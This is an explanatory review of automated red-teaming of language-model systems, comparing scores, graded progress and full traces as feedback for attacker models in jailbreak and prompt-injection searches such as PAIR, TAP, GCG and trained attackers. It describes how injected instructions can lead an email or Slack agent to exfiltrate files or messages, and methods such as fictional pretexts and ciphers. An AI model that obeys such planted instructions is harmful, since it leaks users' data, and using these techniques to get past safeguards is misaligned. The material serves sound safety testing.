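# Scores or full traces: which feedback better guides automated red-teaming of language-model systems

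## What can an automated red-teamer learn from a failed attempt?

Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually a second language model, to search for inputs that make a language-model system violate its rules or its purpose. Developers use the attacks it finds to measure how robust a system is, and often to train the next version. The program looks mainly for two kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a chat model produces content that its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or a browser) follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a message or web page, as though the user had written them.

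The search is a loop. The attacker, the program doing the searching, writes an attempt. The target, the model or agent under test, runs on it. An evaluator then assesses how far the attempt succeeded. This may be a language model acting as judge, a trained classifier, or a programmatic check, such as a few lines of code that search an outbox for a forbidden message. The score is the evaluator's verdict as a number, either binary (failed or succeeded) or graded (for example, 1 to 10). Some information about the attempt goes back to the attacker, and the loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the attacker has used up its query budget, the number of times it may run the target.

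Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), a term with two meanings that produce very different numbers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public contest in attacking an email assistant, reports the share of attempts that succeed. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports the share of test goals for which at least one attempt succeeds, and states how many attempts each goal was allowed. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, the share of goals broken within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5 percent rate per attempt would become 64 percent per goal after twenty attempts.

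Most attempts against current targets fail. When Damianakis and Psounis ran a standard benchmark's stock attack once per scenario, it worked in 10.4 percent of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in 4.1 percent on Claude Haiku 5.5. An expected failure carries very little information. At a success rate of 4.1 percent, learning that an attempt failed gives −log₂(0.959), or about 0.06, bits of information, compared with one bit from a fair coin toss. To improve quickly, an attacker needs to know more than that it failed.

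### Two runs with the same score

Suppose an employee asks an email agent to summarise the morning's unread mail. One message, from an attacker, contains planted instructions to send a budget file to an address outside the company. (OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the danger with much the same scenario, using tax documents.) The evaluator is a short program that checks whether the file reached that address.

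In Run A, the agent reads the planted text, finds it suspicious, warns the user and finishes the summary. In Run B, the agent obeys the planted text, finds the file and calls the mail tool. The tool returns an error because the company allows only internal recipients, so the agent gives up and writes the summary. No file arrives in either run, so both score zero.

In Run A, the agent behaved as the company wants. In Run B, the agent failed and a setting in the mail tool prevented the damage, but the next tool may have no such setting. After Run A, the attacker has to change how the request comes across to the agent, whereas after Run B the wording already works and the obstacle is the recipient rule. Whether the attacker can know this depends on the feedback it receives.

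| Feedback to the attacker | Run A: the agent refused | Run B: the tool rejected the address |
|---|---|---|
| Binary score | 0 | 0 |
| Graded score (open message, find file, call mail tool, deliver) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Target's token probabilities | A call to the mail tool was unlikely | A call to the mail tool was likely |
| Evaluator's written reason | The file did not reach the outsider | The file did not reach the outsider |
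| Diagnosis | The agent took the request for an outsider's and declined | The agent complied, but the tool accepts only internal recipients |
| Reply alone | A summary with a warning | An ordinary summary |
| Full trace | Message opened, reasoning about the sender, no further tool call | Message opened, file found, mail tool called, error returned |

Ambiguous zeros also occur in real experiments. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, agents handle banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions, and a program then inspects the state of the simulated accounts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that this check counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack even if the agent tried to do what the attacker asked. *AgentDojo* itself reported that weak models often start following the injected instructions but fail to complete the attacker's goal, so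 a low ASR can reflect incompetence as well as caution. *Render Before Reading* reports another kind of zero with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack succeeded under the default instructions, but the traces showed that the agent was often only postponing financial actions it found underspecified. The experiments therefore used instructions that told the agent it had enough information to act.

A graded score recovers part of the difference. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the target's sequence of tool calls a progress score, such as 3/4, and the scale in the table is modeled on it. In *T-MAP* (2026), a language model assigns a level from 0 for refusals to 3 for completed actions, which would put Run B somewhere in between. How much this helps depends on how many failures are near misses. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, counts engagement with planted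 content separately from completed attacks. Agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4 percent of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 17.1 percent, so about two in three engagements did not lead to a completed attack. Some attacks produce few near misses against newer models. Across four attack types that work through the page environment, engagement never exceeded 5.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol or 2.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a progress score would nearly always be at the bottom of its scale. Direct prompt injection, a separate attack type, still succeeded against these two models in 32.5 and 32.9 percent of cases, respectively.

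A graded signal can also be split into separate flags for different parts of an attack. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* never saw the assistant's output, but after each submission they received five yes-or-no flags: whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the email had evaded the defences, whether the assistant had called the mail tool, and whether the recipient and the content were correct. Separate flags can reveal a conflict between stages that a single overall verdict would hide. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that emails caught by the defences had much higher tool-call rates than emails that evaded them, so the wording that got the assistant to act also tended to get the email caught.

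Token probabilities are finer still. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an attacker with access to those probabilities can measure how close a refusing target came to complying. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, describe an earlier attack, Adversarial Reasoning, that works this way. It takes a compliant opening y₁…yₙ and computes the target's loss on it given the prompt x:

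L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

A lower loss means that the target is more likely to begin its reply with that opening. The loss usually changes slightly with each rewording, even while the binary score stays at zero. Computing it requires access to the target's internals, so Yuan and colleagues instead use the probability that the judge model answers "No", which measures the judge's confidence rather than how likely the target is to comply. The target's probabilities would be of little use in Run B, because the model was already complying and the mail tool was the obstacle.

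An evaluator's written reason justifies its verdict, whereas a diagnosis uses the trace to explain why the attempt failed or succeeded. That the file did not reach the outsider justifies both zeros but doesn't help in choosing the next attempt. In AutoPI, a judge model reads a condensed transcript after a failure and returns one of a fixed set of failure modes, for example that the agent treated the planted text as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place. The judge adds one factual sentence on why. Damianakis and Psounis instructed the judge not to propose a fix and left that to the attacker. *T-MAP* requires more detail, with a label of success or failure and a short reason for every step from one tool call to the next.

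The trace is the unedited record of the target's replies, its tool calls, the results those tools returned and, where visible, its reasoning. A chatbot's reply is most of its trace, but an agent's reply alone can mislead the attacker. An attacker that reads only the ordinary summary from Run B would probably conclude that the agent had overlooked the planted text, but the tool calls show that the agent obeyed it. Visible reasoning can also show why an agent refused, though few attackers get to read it. AutoPI's transcripts contained no reasoning for any of its targets, whereas OpenAI gives its in-house attacker the full reasoning and action trace of the company's browser agent. OpenAI calls this richer than "a single pass/fail signal" and counts it as an advantage over outsiders. That is plausible, but OpenAI's post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the trace.

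### What the evaluator reads and what the attacker reads

A comparison of scores with traces can conflate three choices: what the evaluator reads, what the attacker reads, and what the attacker's side does with that information.

An evaluator can examine a full trace and report only a score. The judge in *T-MAP* reads the whole trace to assign a level from 0 to 3, and the contest platform in *LLMail-Inject* had access to the assistant's output while contestants saw only flags. The reverse also occurs. AgentDojo's program checks the final state of the accounts, but AutoPI's attacker, which uses that program's verdict, can also draw on the transcript. So a "score-based" method may have an evaluator that examines every tool call, while a "trace-based" method may judge success without using the trace.

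Feedback can guide selection, which is the choice of which earlier attempts to keep, and proposal, which is the decision about what to write next. Scores and traces can each serve both uses, though some systems use scores for selection and traces for proposal. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), language-model judges decide whether a run caused harm. If it did, the attacker varies the attack. If it didn't, the attacker uses the execution trace to find the blocked step and the missing precondition, then repairs the attack. AutoPI also uses its diagnoses only for proposal. *T-MAP*, however, uses traces for selection by having a model compare two of them and pick the better attack, and a score placed in an attacker's prompt can influence what it writes next. An experiment that replaces a score with a trace may therefore change several things at once, and its result is hard to interpret unless the design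 holds the others constant.

### PAIR, an early method that used both

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method that searches for jailbreaks in chat models. The attacker, a language model, receives a goal and writes a prompt P. The target answers with a reply R and keeps no memory of earlier attempts. A judge assigns a score S. If the attempt failed, the program adds P, R and S to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new prompt. In long runs, the program drops the oldest turns so that the history fits into the attacker's context.

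Before each new prompt, PAIR's attacker must also write an "improvement" note, a few sentences that interpret the target's last reply and explain how the prompt should change. PAIR therefore already combined a score, the reply and the attacker's own written diagnosis of the failure.

How much the score contributed depends on the judge. The attacker's instructions describe a scale from 1 to 10 and tell it to maximise the number. GPT-4, one of six judges that the team compared, grades on that scale, and the team counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. But the published algorithm uses a binary verdict, which in the main experiments came from Llama Guard, a classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. Because the loop stops at the first success, every binary score in the history is the same failing score. The attacker could therefore learn how failed attempts differed only from the target's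 replies.

PAIR ran up to 30 conversations of three turns each per goal, for a maximum of 90 queries. It succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against the open model Vicuna and 48 against GPT-4, but only 4 against Llama-2 and none against Claude-2. Successes on Vicuna took 10 queries on average, while GCG, an attack that optimises individual tokens using access to the target's internals, was allowed about 256,000. It is unclear how much of this large gain in efficiency came from feedback. Chao and colleagues found that a jailbreak was most likely on the first or second query, and the first query in each conversation is written without feedback. Performance dropped in conversations of more than 50 turns because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

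One of their tests bears on the diagnosis. When they removed the instructions for the improvement note, the share of goals broken on Vicuna fell from 93 to 87 percent, and queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. Removing the example attacks from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the share to 76 percent. The attacker still received both the reply and the score in each variant, so the test roughly measures the value of writing the diagnosis down but cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the reply. The method is old but still serves as a baseline. Yuan and colleagues cite results from other work in which it broke 72.5 percent of goals on GPT-5.1, 38.5 percent on GPT-5.2 and 13.0 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5.

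### Sorting methods by their feedback signal

Yuan and colleagues, whose AgenticRed system uses a language model to design entire red-teaming programs, sort earlier methods by the signal that drives them. They classify TAP, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo as relying mainly on text, and reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker on its scores, as relying on numbers. PAIR and Adversarial Reasoning combine a language model's reasoning with a numerical signal. The researchers think text-driven methods may have low attack success rates because they lack fine-grained quantitative information, while reinforcement learning struggles because rewards are too sparse when the target is strong.

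Their results only partly support the first half of this claim. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the text-driven AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 36 percent of requests against Llama-2-7B and 62 percent against Llama-3-8B, well behind Adversarial Reasoning at 60 and 88 percent. On Qwen3-8B, however, AutoDAN-Turbo was slightly ahead, at 83 percent to 80, and PAIR reached only 47. The comparisons are also between whole methods, which differ in many ways besides feedback. When PAIR's judge is binary, PAIR belongs in the mixed group more by design than in practice.

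The same paper has a starker contrast, between some feedback and none. In a first trial, the designing model wrote attack programs that could not query the target or the judge, and the best of them broke 2 percent of goals on Llama-2-7B. With access to both, AgenticRed's programs reached 96 percent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the early failure partly to the missing signals. Feedback alone can't account for the gap, because the first trial used GPT-3.5 as the designer and started from general reasoning programs, while the later one used GPT-5 and started from programs already built for red-teaming.

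## How does a numeric score guide the search for attacks?

The simplest searches need a score only to recognise success. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker writes N attempts independently, the evaluator scores them, and the program keeps the best one or stops at the first success. Best-of-N is a useful baseline because a method that learns from feedback should beat the same number of independent attempts.

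Repeating an attack helps less when its successes cluster on a few goals. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked AgentDojo's agents on 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. One version of their search wrote a separate injection for each pair, and another looked for wording that would work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, the two versions succeeded in 4.5 and 4.7 percent of runs, but over four separate attempts the general wording broke 30 percent of the pairs at least once, and the tailored injections only about 14 percent. The tailored injections kept succeeding on the same few pairs, so repeating them helped less.

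### Pruning a tree of attempts

A score can also decide which attempts are worth developing. In *Tree of Attacks* (2023), Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues extended PAIR's single chain of attempts to a branching tree, a method they named TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each prompt in the tree (four, in the experiments).
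2. The evaluator reads the variations before the target does and discards any that have drifted away from the original request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator grades each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. If the tree holds more than ten prompts, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The attacker then refines the surviving prompts for up to ten rounds, with their earlier replies and scores in its history. On 50 harmful requests, TAP got GPT-4-Turbo, then the leading commercial model, to comply with 84 percent, using 22.5 queries on average. PAIR succeeded on 44 percent, with an average of 47.1 queries. To find the source of the gain, Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP without branching and, separately, without the off-topic filter. In an appendix, they also replaced the ten-point grade with a binary score.

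| Version of TAP, against GPT-4-Turbo | Requests broken | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Full method, binary score | 86% | 23.4 |

Without branching, each search is a single chain, so the team repeated it 40 times per request and counted a success if any repetition worked. A single branching search still did much better than the 40 chains together. The off-topic filter saves queries by removing prompts before they reach the target. It also keeps those prompts out of the later selection by score. The judge's instructions give a 1 both to a refusal and to an irrelevant answer, so an off-topic prompt can tie with an on-topic prompt that the target refused. If there are enough off-topic prompts, they can take all ten places.

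Neither of these tests removed selection by score, though the binary version came closest. As in PAIR, every failure gets the same binary score, so the program has to choose arbitrarily which ten prompts to keep. That version still did as well as the original (the two-point difference is one request out of 50), perhaps because selection by score starts late. One request grows into four prompts in the first round and sixteen in the second, so if the filter rejects nothing, the program has no reason to delete any by score until the target has answered 20 queries. The mean of 22.5 queries includes failed searches, which usually run longest, so many successful searches probably ended before the score had eliminated any prompts. In this experiment the score mainly served to end the search, and the attacker could still learn from the target's replies. Ranking might matter more against a harder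 target, where searches run longer, but the test does not cover that case.

### Archives and token-by-token search

A search that always keeps the highest-scoring attempts can end up with near-copies of one idea. Some evolutionary searches avoid this with an archive, a grid in which each cell holds attempts of a particular kind. Each attempt is compared mainly with others in its own cell, so one with a mediocre score can survive if it differs enough from the leaders, and variants of it may score higher.

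In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split injections into pieces, plant them in long documents, and use an archive to refine them. The archive is a grid with eight columns for the injection's length and eight rows for how far its wording has moved from the starting version. In each round, the program selects four parents, a language model writes up to six new versions, and the target is run on each one. With nine starting injections and a limit of 20 rounds, a search runs the target at most 129 times.

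The search also stops if the best score has not risen for eight rounds. A binary score could not rise until an attack worked, so a search with no success would end after at most 57 runs. A graded score lets the search continue as long as it is making progress.

The method broke an average of 61.4 percent of task-and-goal pairs across seven target models, while a fixed attack of the same kind broke 5.1 percent. The gap is partly due to repeated tries, since the method could make up to 129 attempts and the fixed attack involved no search. The main rival method, which keeps the planted instruction whole, reached 32.8 percent. Lee and colleagues gave that rival the same grades and written feedback, so its lower result reflects the form of the attack, and the comparison doesn't test the value of grading.

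Token probabilities provide a much finer score, the target's loss on a compliant opening. GCG searches for a string of tokens that lowers this loss. At each step, it uses the loss's gradient, which estimates how small changes would affect the loss, to choose candidate token replacements. It then measures the loss for each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest. Hofer and colleagues used an opening sentence in which the agent says it will carry out the attacker's goal. They tested 256 candidates per step for 800 steps, or about 205,000 per run.

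They then replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and kept everything else the same. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, random search succeeded in about 33 percent of runs and the gradient version in about 25 percent. On this problem, the gradient's suggestions evidently helped little, and most of the progress came from measuring the loss and keeping the best candidate. A random replacement usually makes the attack worse, but among 256 of them there is often one that lowers the loss slightly, and the score is fine-grained enough to show the difference.

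The attack with the coarser score was more successful, however. An adaptation of TAP to agents, with grades from 1 to 10, succeeded in 44.6 percent of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 23.0 percent for GCG. Each TAP search took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG. TAP's attacker was GPT-5, which could read the agent's response and write a plausible instruction, whereas GCG can only swap tokens. A capable attacker can therefore outperform a crude one even when its scores are less precise. GCG's loss also measures how the reply begins rather than what the agent does, and GCG cannot compute it for a closed model such as GPT-5. Injections that GCG had optimised on open models succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of runs against GPT-5.

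### When success is rare

TAP finds far fewer successful attacks on recent models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, TAP's agent version succeeded on 66.7 percent of 81 task-and-goal pairs with GPT-4.1, 17.3 percent with GPT-5.1 and 2.5 percent (two pairs) with GPT-5.6-Luna. These rates are for whole searches, so a single attempt must succeed less often.

At such rates even the average binary verdict, which allows for the occasional success, carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

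H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When 1 percent of attempts succeed, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. A success provides 6.6 bits, but successes are rare.

A graded score helps by distinguishing better failed attempts from worse ones. Suppose that of every 100 attempts, 95 get the lowest grade, four get an intermediate grade and one succeeds. Each grade then gives about 0.32 bits of information on average, four times as much as a pass/fail verdict. This figure overstates the useful information, because some of the variation will be noise in the judge's marking. Knowing how well an attempt did also does not necessarily show what to change.

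Reinforcement learning suffers most from the shortage, because it has to learn from differences between scores. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train attackers with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For one goal, the attacker writes a group of attempts, and each attempt earns a reward r between 0 and 1. The training program then computes the attempt's advantage relative to its group:

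A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

An update raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the number shows which attempt was better but not which words made it better.

If runs are grouped in twelves and 1 percent of them succeed, the chance that a group contains no success is 0.99¹², or about 89 percent. With a binary score, all twelve rewards in such a group are zero, and so is their standard deviation. Bullwinkel and colleagues set every advantage to zero in that case, so the group's rewards produce no update. A thousand runs of the target make 83 full groups, of which only nine or ten would produce an update from their rewards.

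Suppose that a graded evaluator gives eleven attempts 0.1 and one attempt 0.4. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.083, so each of the eleven receives an advantage of about −0.3 and the twelfth receives about 3.3. The attacker learns to write attempts more like the twelfth, even though no attempt succeeded.

One full success among eleven complete failures gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A graded score therefore helps by making updates possible in groups that contain no success, not by making updates larger. The division also magnifies noise. Eleven scores of 0.10 and one of 0.11 again give −0.3 and 3.3, so a tiny inconsistency in the judge's scoring can move the attacker as far as a full success would.

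Graded scores also give little guidance when the target rarely engages with an attack at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5's highest engagement rate with ANGLER's page-environment attacks was 2.3 percent. At that rate, a grade that rose only with engagement would be the same for every attack in about three quarters of groups of twelve.

### What the trained attackers learned

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained small open models to attack GPT-4.1 and measured the share of test requests on which each attacker succeeded. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model. Before training, it succeeded on 0.5 percent of HarmBench requests in a single turn, partly because it repeatedly classified the task as adversarial and censored its own output. At that rate, 96 percent of the study's groups of eight attempts would contain no success. After training, it succeeded on 71.0 percent of requests.

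The reward for the target's reply was graded, and two further rewards helped when the target refused everything, because they can vary even when every attack fails. One graded the attacker's prompt for staying on the goal, following the assigned strategy and being coherent. The other graded the attacker's reasoning, with a score near zero if the attacker was unwilling to carry out the task. These two rewards can teach an attacker to write clear and relevant prompts, but only the reward for the reply reflects whether a prompt works. The program standardises each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with large swings does not dominate the total. In the experiment, an attacker trained on this mixture improved from almost no success. No attacker was trained on binary verdicts for comparison, so how much the grades contributed is unknown.

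For attacks over several turns, each turn received its own reward. A prompt scored well if it drew a compliant reply and near zero if it drew a refusal, regardless of the rest of the conversation. The attacker also read each reply before writing its next message, whereas SEMA, an earlier method, writes all its messages in advance. With the same 14-billion-parameter base model, the new attacker succeeded on 91.0 percent of HarmBench requests and SEMA on 84.5 percent. On AdvBench, which both methods drew on for training, SEMA was slightly ahead, by 92.5 percent to 90.0. Against three models that neither attacker had faced in training, the new attacker still led on HarmBench, by nine to eleven points. The researchers suggest that reading the replies may explain why it did better on unfamiliar requests, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

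Training on a score also narrowed the attacks. In a separate test, the attacker without any countermeasure came to present almost every request as research for a crime novel or thriller. GRPO rewards attacks that work and gives no extra reward for a new approach. A bonus for less predictable wording reduced the repetition somewhat, but it lowered the attacker's success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 percent, and the attempts still relied on a few fictional or professional pretexts. An archive prevents some of this by reserving places for unusual attempts, provided that its grid measures the right kind of difference. A grid that sorts by length and wording could still fill with sixty-four versions of the same pretext.

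The same shortage of variation affects a defender that trains against the attacker. Its reward for a harmful request is one minus the attacker's, so it learns little while the attacker keeps failing. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both sides untrained, the defender quickly dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Starting with a trained attacker produced a safer defender. On average over three training runs, 4.9 percent of HarmBench attacks succeeded against it, compared with 7.1 percent when both sides started untrained.

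### Giving credit for partial progress

If success is too rare to learn from, the evaluator has to recognise attempts that came close. The most flexible way is to have a language model grade each attempt. In Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP, the judge is given the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it and the agent's first response. It then grades, from 1 to 10, how far the agent intends to follow the attacker. In the earlier email-agent example, Run B would earn a high grade because the agent tried to send the file, and Run A would earn a low one. Because the grade is based on apparent intention, it can also be high when the agent agrees to the attacker's request but then fails to carry it out.

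The judge in *Divide and Inject* first decides whether an attack succeeded. If it did, it scores 10. If not, the judge grades it from 1 to 9. Low grades go to attacks with little effect, middle grades to those that conveyed part of their instruction, and high grades to those in which the agent tried the action but got the tool, recipient or another detail wrong. An attack judged successful therefore always ranks above a near miss in the search.

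A program can also measure progress without a judge. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* describes TrajRed, a system that trains an attacker on how far the target agent advances through a known harmful sequence of tool calls. The red team lists the K calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. After a run, the program counts how many of them the agent made in order, starting from the first and allowing other calls in between. If it counts M, the score is M/K.

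In one example from a simulated Slack workspace, the attacker's goal was to copy the messages from all channels to an outside website. The path had six steps: list the channels, read four of them and post the text. A stock injection scored 5/6 although nothing was posted. But the user had asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages, which would also involve listing and reading the channels, so an agent that ignored the injection would probably score nearly the same. In the same study, overlap between the tools for the user's task and those on the attacker's path also correlated with higher progress scores (0.21) but not with more successful attacks (−0.01).

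The score can also be too low, because it recognises only one route. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, a rival method succeeded in 19.0 percent of runs but had an average progress score of 11.9 percent. A completed path scores 1, so some successful attacks must have taken a different route and received less than full credit. TrajRed's success rates come from AgentDojo's check of the final state, so the problem affects the training signal but not the reported results.

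To train the attacker, TrajRed compares attempts in pairs. For each combination of user task, attacker's goal and starting template, the attacker writes ten versions, and the target runs on each. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, then raises the probability of the better version in a pair relative to the worse one. TrajRed ignores pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1 and weights the rest by the size of the gap ΔR:

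loss = −ΔR · log σ(β(m⁺ − m⁻))

Here m⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio of the better version's current probability to its probability when training began, m⁻ is the same quantity for the worse version, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one version got the agent through three of four steps and the other through none, the pair has three times the weight of a pair that differs by one step.

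*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* compares this method with simpler kinds of training, on held-out tasks with Qwen3-4B as the target. The untrained attacker succeeded in 28.0 percent of runs. Training on pairs of one success and one failure raised the rate to 37.0 percent. Training the attacker to prefer whichever attempt made more progress, without weights, produced a success rate below 37.0 percent, although the agents advanced further along the harmful path on average. Adding the weights raised the success rate to 41.8 percent.

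This is a fairly direct comparison of binary and graded feedback, and the benefit is modest. Progress scores helped only when large differences were weighted more heavily than small ones. Without that weighting, the attacker seems to have learned to make the agent start the task rather than finish it. The gain of 4.8 points is also uncertain, because the average counts each category equally, although the test set has only 14 travel pairs and 16 Slack pairs, compared with 82 workspace pairs. RL-Hammer, an outside method that uses GRPO and rewards only final success, reached only 16.6 percent. That is consistent with the explanation that binary rewards give the attacker too little signal, but RL-Hammer also writes its injections freely, whereas TrajRed refines six established templates.

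Partial credit creates a risk that the attacker will collect it for something other than the goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this by multiplying. Their judge grades a reply from 0 to 10 on its fit with the attacker's goal (a), its harmfulness (c) and its detail (d), and the reward is

a(c + d) / 200

A detailed and harmful reply that is off-topic, with a = 0, c = 8 and d = 9, scores 0, whereas a simple average of the three grades would give it 0.57. The drawback is that multiplication also lowers the scores of weak but relevant replies. A reply with a 3 on every scale scores 0.09 instead of 0.30. This does little harm under GRPO, since dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences out again, but it would affect a search that stops at a fixed threshold or compares scores across goals.

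### Running the same attempt several times

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an attempt may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The original TAP experiments avoided this where possible by setting the targets to give the same answer every time. A deployed agent's answers may vary, and a small variation early in a long task can lead to a different series of tool calls. One remedy is to run each attempt several times, with a new random seed for the target each time, and use the average as its score.

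Suppose attempt X works 30 percent of the time and attempt Y works 10 percent of the time. If each is run once, X has a 27 percent chance of scoring higher, Y has a 7 percent chance, and there is a 66 percent chance of a tie. If each is run ten times, X's chance of scoring higher rises to 81 percent while Y's stays at about 7 percent, so the extra runs mostly break ties. They turn a binary score into a graded one, from 0/10 to 10/10, without requiring a judge to rate partial progress.

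Repeating each attempt doesn't solve the problem of rare success. An attempt that works 1 percent of the time will score 0/10 in about nine out of ten such tests, so the ten queries usually provide almost no information. Repetition is most useful once some attempts have begun to work and the search must select which to keep. Repeating a graded judgement also averages out some of the noise that GRPO would otherwise magnify. Hofer and colleagues averaged their judge's grades over several trials during the search, then ran each finished injection six more times to measure its success rate.

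### Where the trace becomes a number

Most of these scores are computed from traces, so the methods differ mainly in where they compress the trace. For example, the judge in *Divide and Inject* reads the whole execution and reduces it to a grade from 1 to 10, which holds at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

Several of the searches select attacks using only a score but give more feedback to the model that writes new ones. TAP prunes by score, while its attacker receives the target's replies. The attacker in Hofer and colleagues' version receives the score, the agent's full response, any tool calls and standard advice that depends on the score. In *Divide and Inject*, the attacker receives the score, the judge's explanation and a summary of the tool calls. The success of these systems therefore isn't evidence that a score alone is enough. GCG and TrajRed come much closer to using only scores. GCG keeps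 the candidate with the lowest loss, and TrajRed's training uses the trace only to calculate the gaps between scores.

Reducing traces to scores at some point in the search has several advantages. A program can sort thousands of scores almost instantly, while comparing traces requires a judgement for every pair. Training methods such as GRPO need a number to set the size and direction of each update, and the resulting changes in the attacker's weights carry over to goals that were not in its training. Scores from different tasks can also be averaged if the scale means roughly the same thing in each. Hofer and colleagues did this to find wording that would work across many tasks. They tested each candidate on 18 task-and-goal pairs, ranked the candidates by mean score, and stopped when 80 percent of the training tasks had passed a threshold.

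When searching for one injection that worked across many tasks, the attacker received the average score and success rate, and its own ability mattered much more than when the injection had to work for only one task. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 36.6 to 44.6 percent of runs for a single task, and from 10.7 to 45.2 percent for many. Most of this difference may arise because it is harder to find one wording that works for many tasks. But an average also doesn't show which tasks failed or what they had in common, and the weaker model may have been less able to work that out.

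## How does an attacker use the full trace?

An attacker must interpret a trace before it can help, whereas a score can guide a search even if no one knows why one attempt did better than another. To use the trace, the attacker finds where the attempt failed, infers why, makes a change that tests the inference, and records the result.

In Run B of the email example, the agent obeyed the planted text, found the budget file and called the mail tool, which returned an error. The error shows where the attack failed. Unless the message gives a reason, the tool may have rejected the recipient or the attachment, or it may have been down. To test whether the recipient was the problem, the attacker can plant the same text with an internal address instead of the outside one. If the file now arrives, the tool was probably rejecting outside recipients. If the same error comes back, the attacker needs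 another explanation. The attacker can record the result to avoid repeating the test later.

Each step requires something different of the attacker model. To find the failure, it must read a long trace accurately and know how the tools normally behave, since many failures produce no error message. To infer the cause, it must consider rival explanations instead of settling on the first. To test an explanation, it must change one thing at a time. An attacker that changes the address, the wording and the attachment together may succeed sooner, but it won't know which change mattered. The attacker's record of this work must remain available after its context window fills, and it should include the explanations that turned out to be wrong.

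*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program, and the agent's notes show these steps. Against GPT-5.4, the agent tried disguising requests with a simple cipher, which worked once in 19 attempts in the first cycle. The replies then showed several ways the attack was failing. In one cycle the model decoded the request but sanitised its answer. In another it answered in the cipher, which the judges could not read, and later it decoded the request and only repeated it. All of these count as failures, but each needed a different fix. After the agent added an instruction aimed at the last problem, the cipher succeeded in 33 to 60 percent of attempts over four cycles.

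The same agent had already read results of this kind for a hundred cycles. In that time, its success rate had rarely passed 5 percent, and none of the new techniques it tried had consistently done better. A trace can show what stopped an attempt, but the attacker still has to think of something that would work. In this run, traces seem to have helped most once an attack was close to working.

### Ways of delivering a trace

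The simplest way to deliver a trace is to paste it into the attacker's prompt, as PAIR and TAP do with the target's replies. The attacker sees the exact wording and the order of events, including details that nobody thought to ask about. But the prompt has limited space. PAIR drops its oldest turns when the history grows too long, and an agent's trace, with dozens of tool results, fills a prompt much faster than a chatbot's reply.

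A coding agent can keep traces as files and open the ones it needs. AutoRISE saves a record of every attempt, with the prompt, the reply, the technique used, and each judge's verdict and reason. The agent can write scripts to search, count and compare these records. Gautam and colleagues also tell the agent to send the program's output to a log file so that it doesn't fill the agent's context. The files keep the full trace, but only the parts the agent opens can influence the next attempt. For example, an agent that searches only for refusals will miss attempts that failed for other reasons.

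An attacker can also have a model read the trace and pass on a diagnosis. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early jailbreaking system built this way. After each attempt, an evaluator scored the target's reply from 1 to 5 and analysed the target's apparent intent, its confidence and the safeguards it showed. A short-term memory held the scores and advice from the last few attempts, while a long-term memory held known strategies and summaries of past successes. A planner then chose one of five actions: return to the original goal, change the strategy, reword the prompt, send the same prompt again, or stop. Resending was meant for cases where the strategy had already worked several times, so the failure might be bad luck. The evaluator, which did the reading, ran on GPT-4, and the other roles ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

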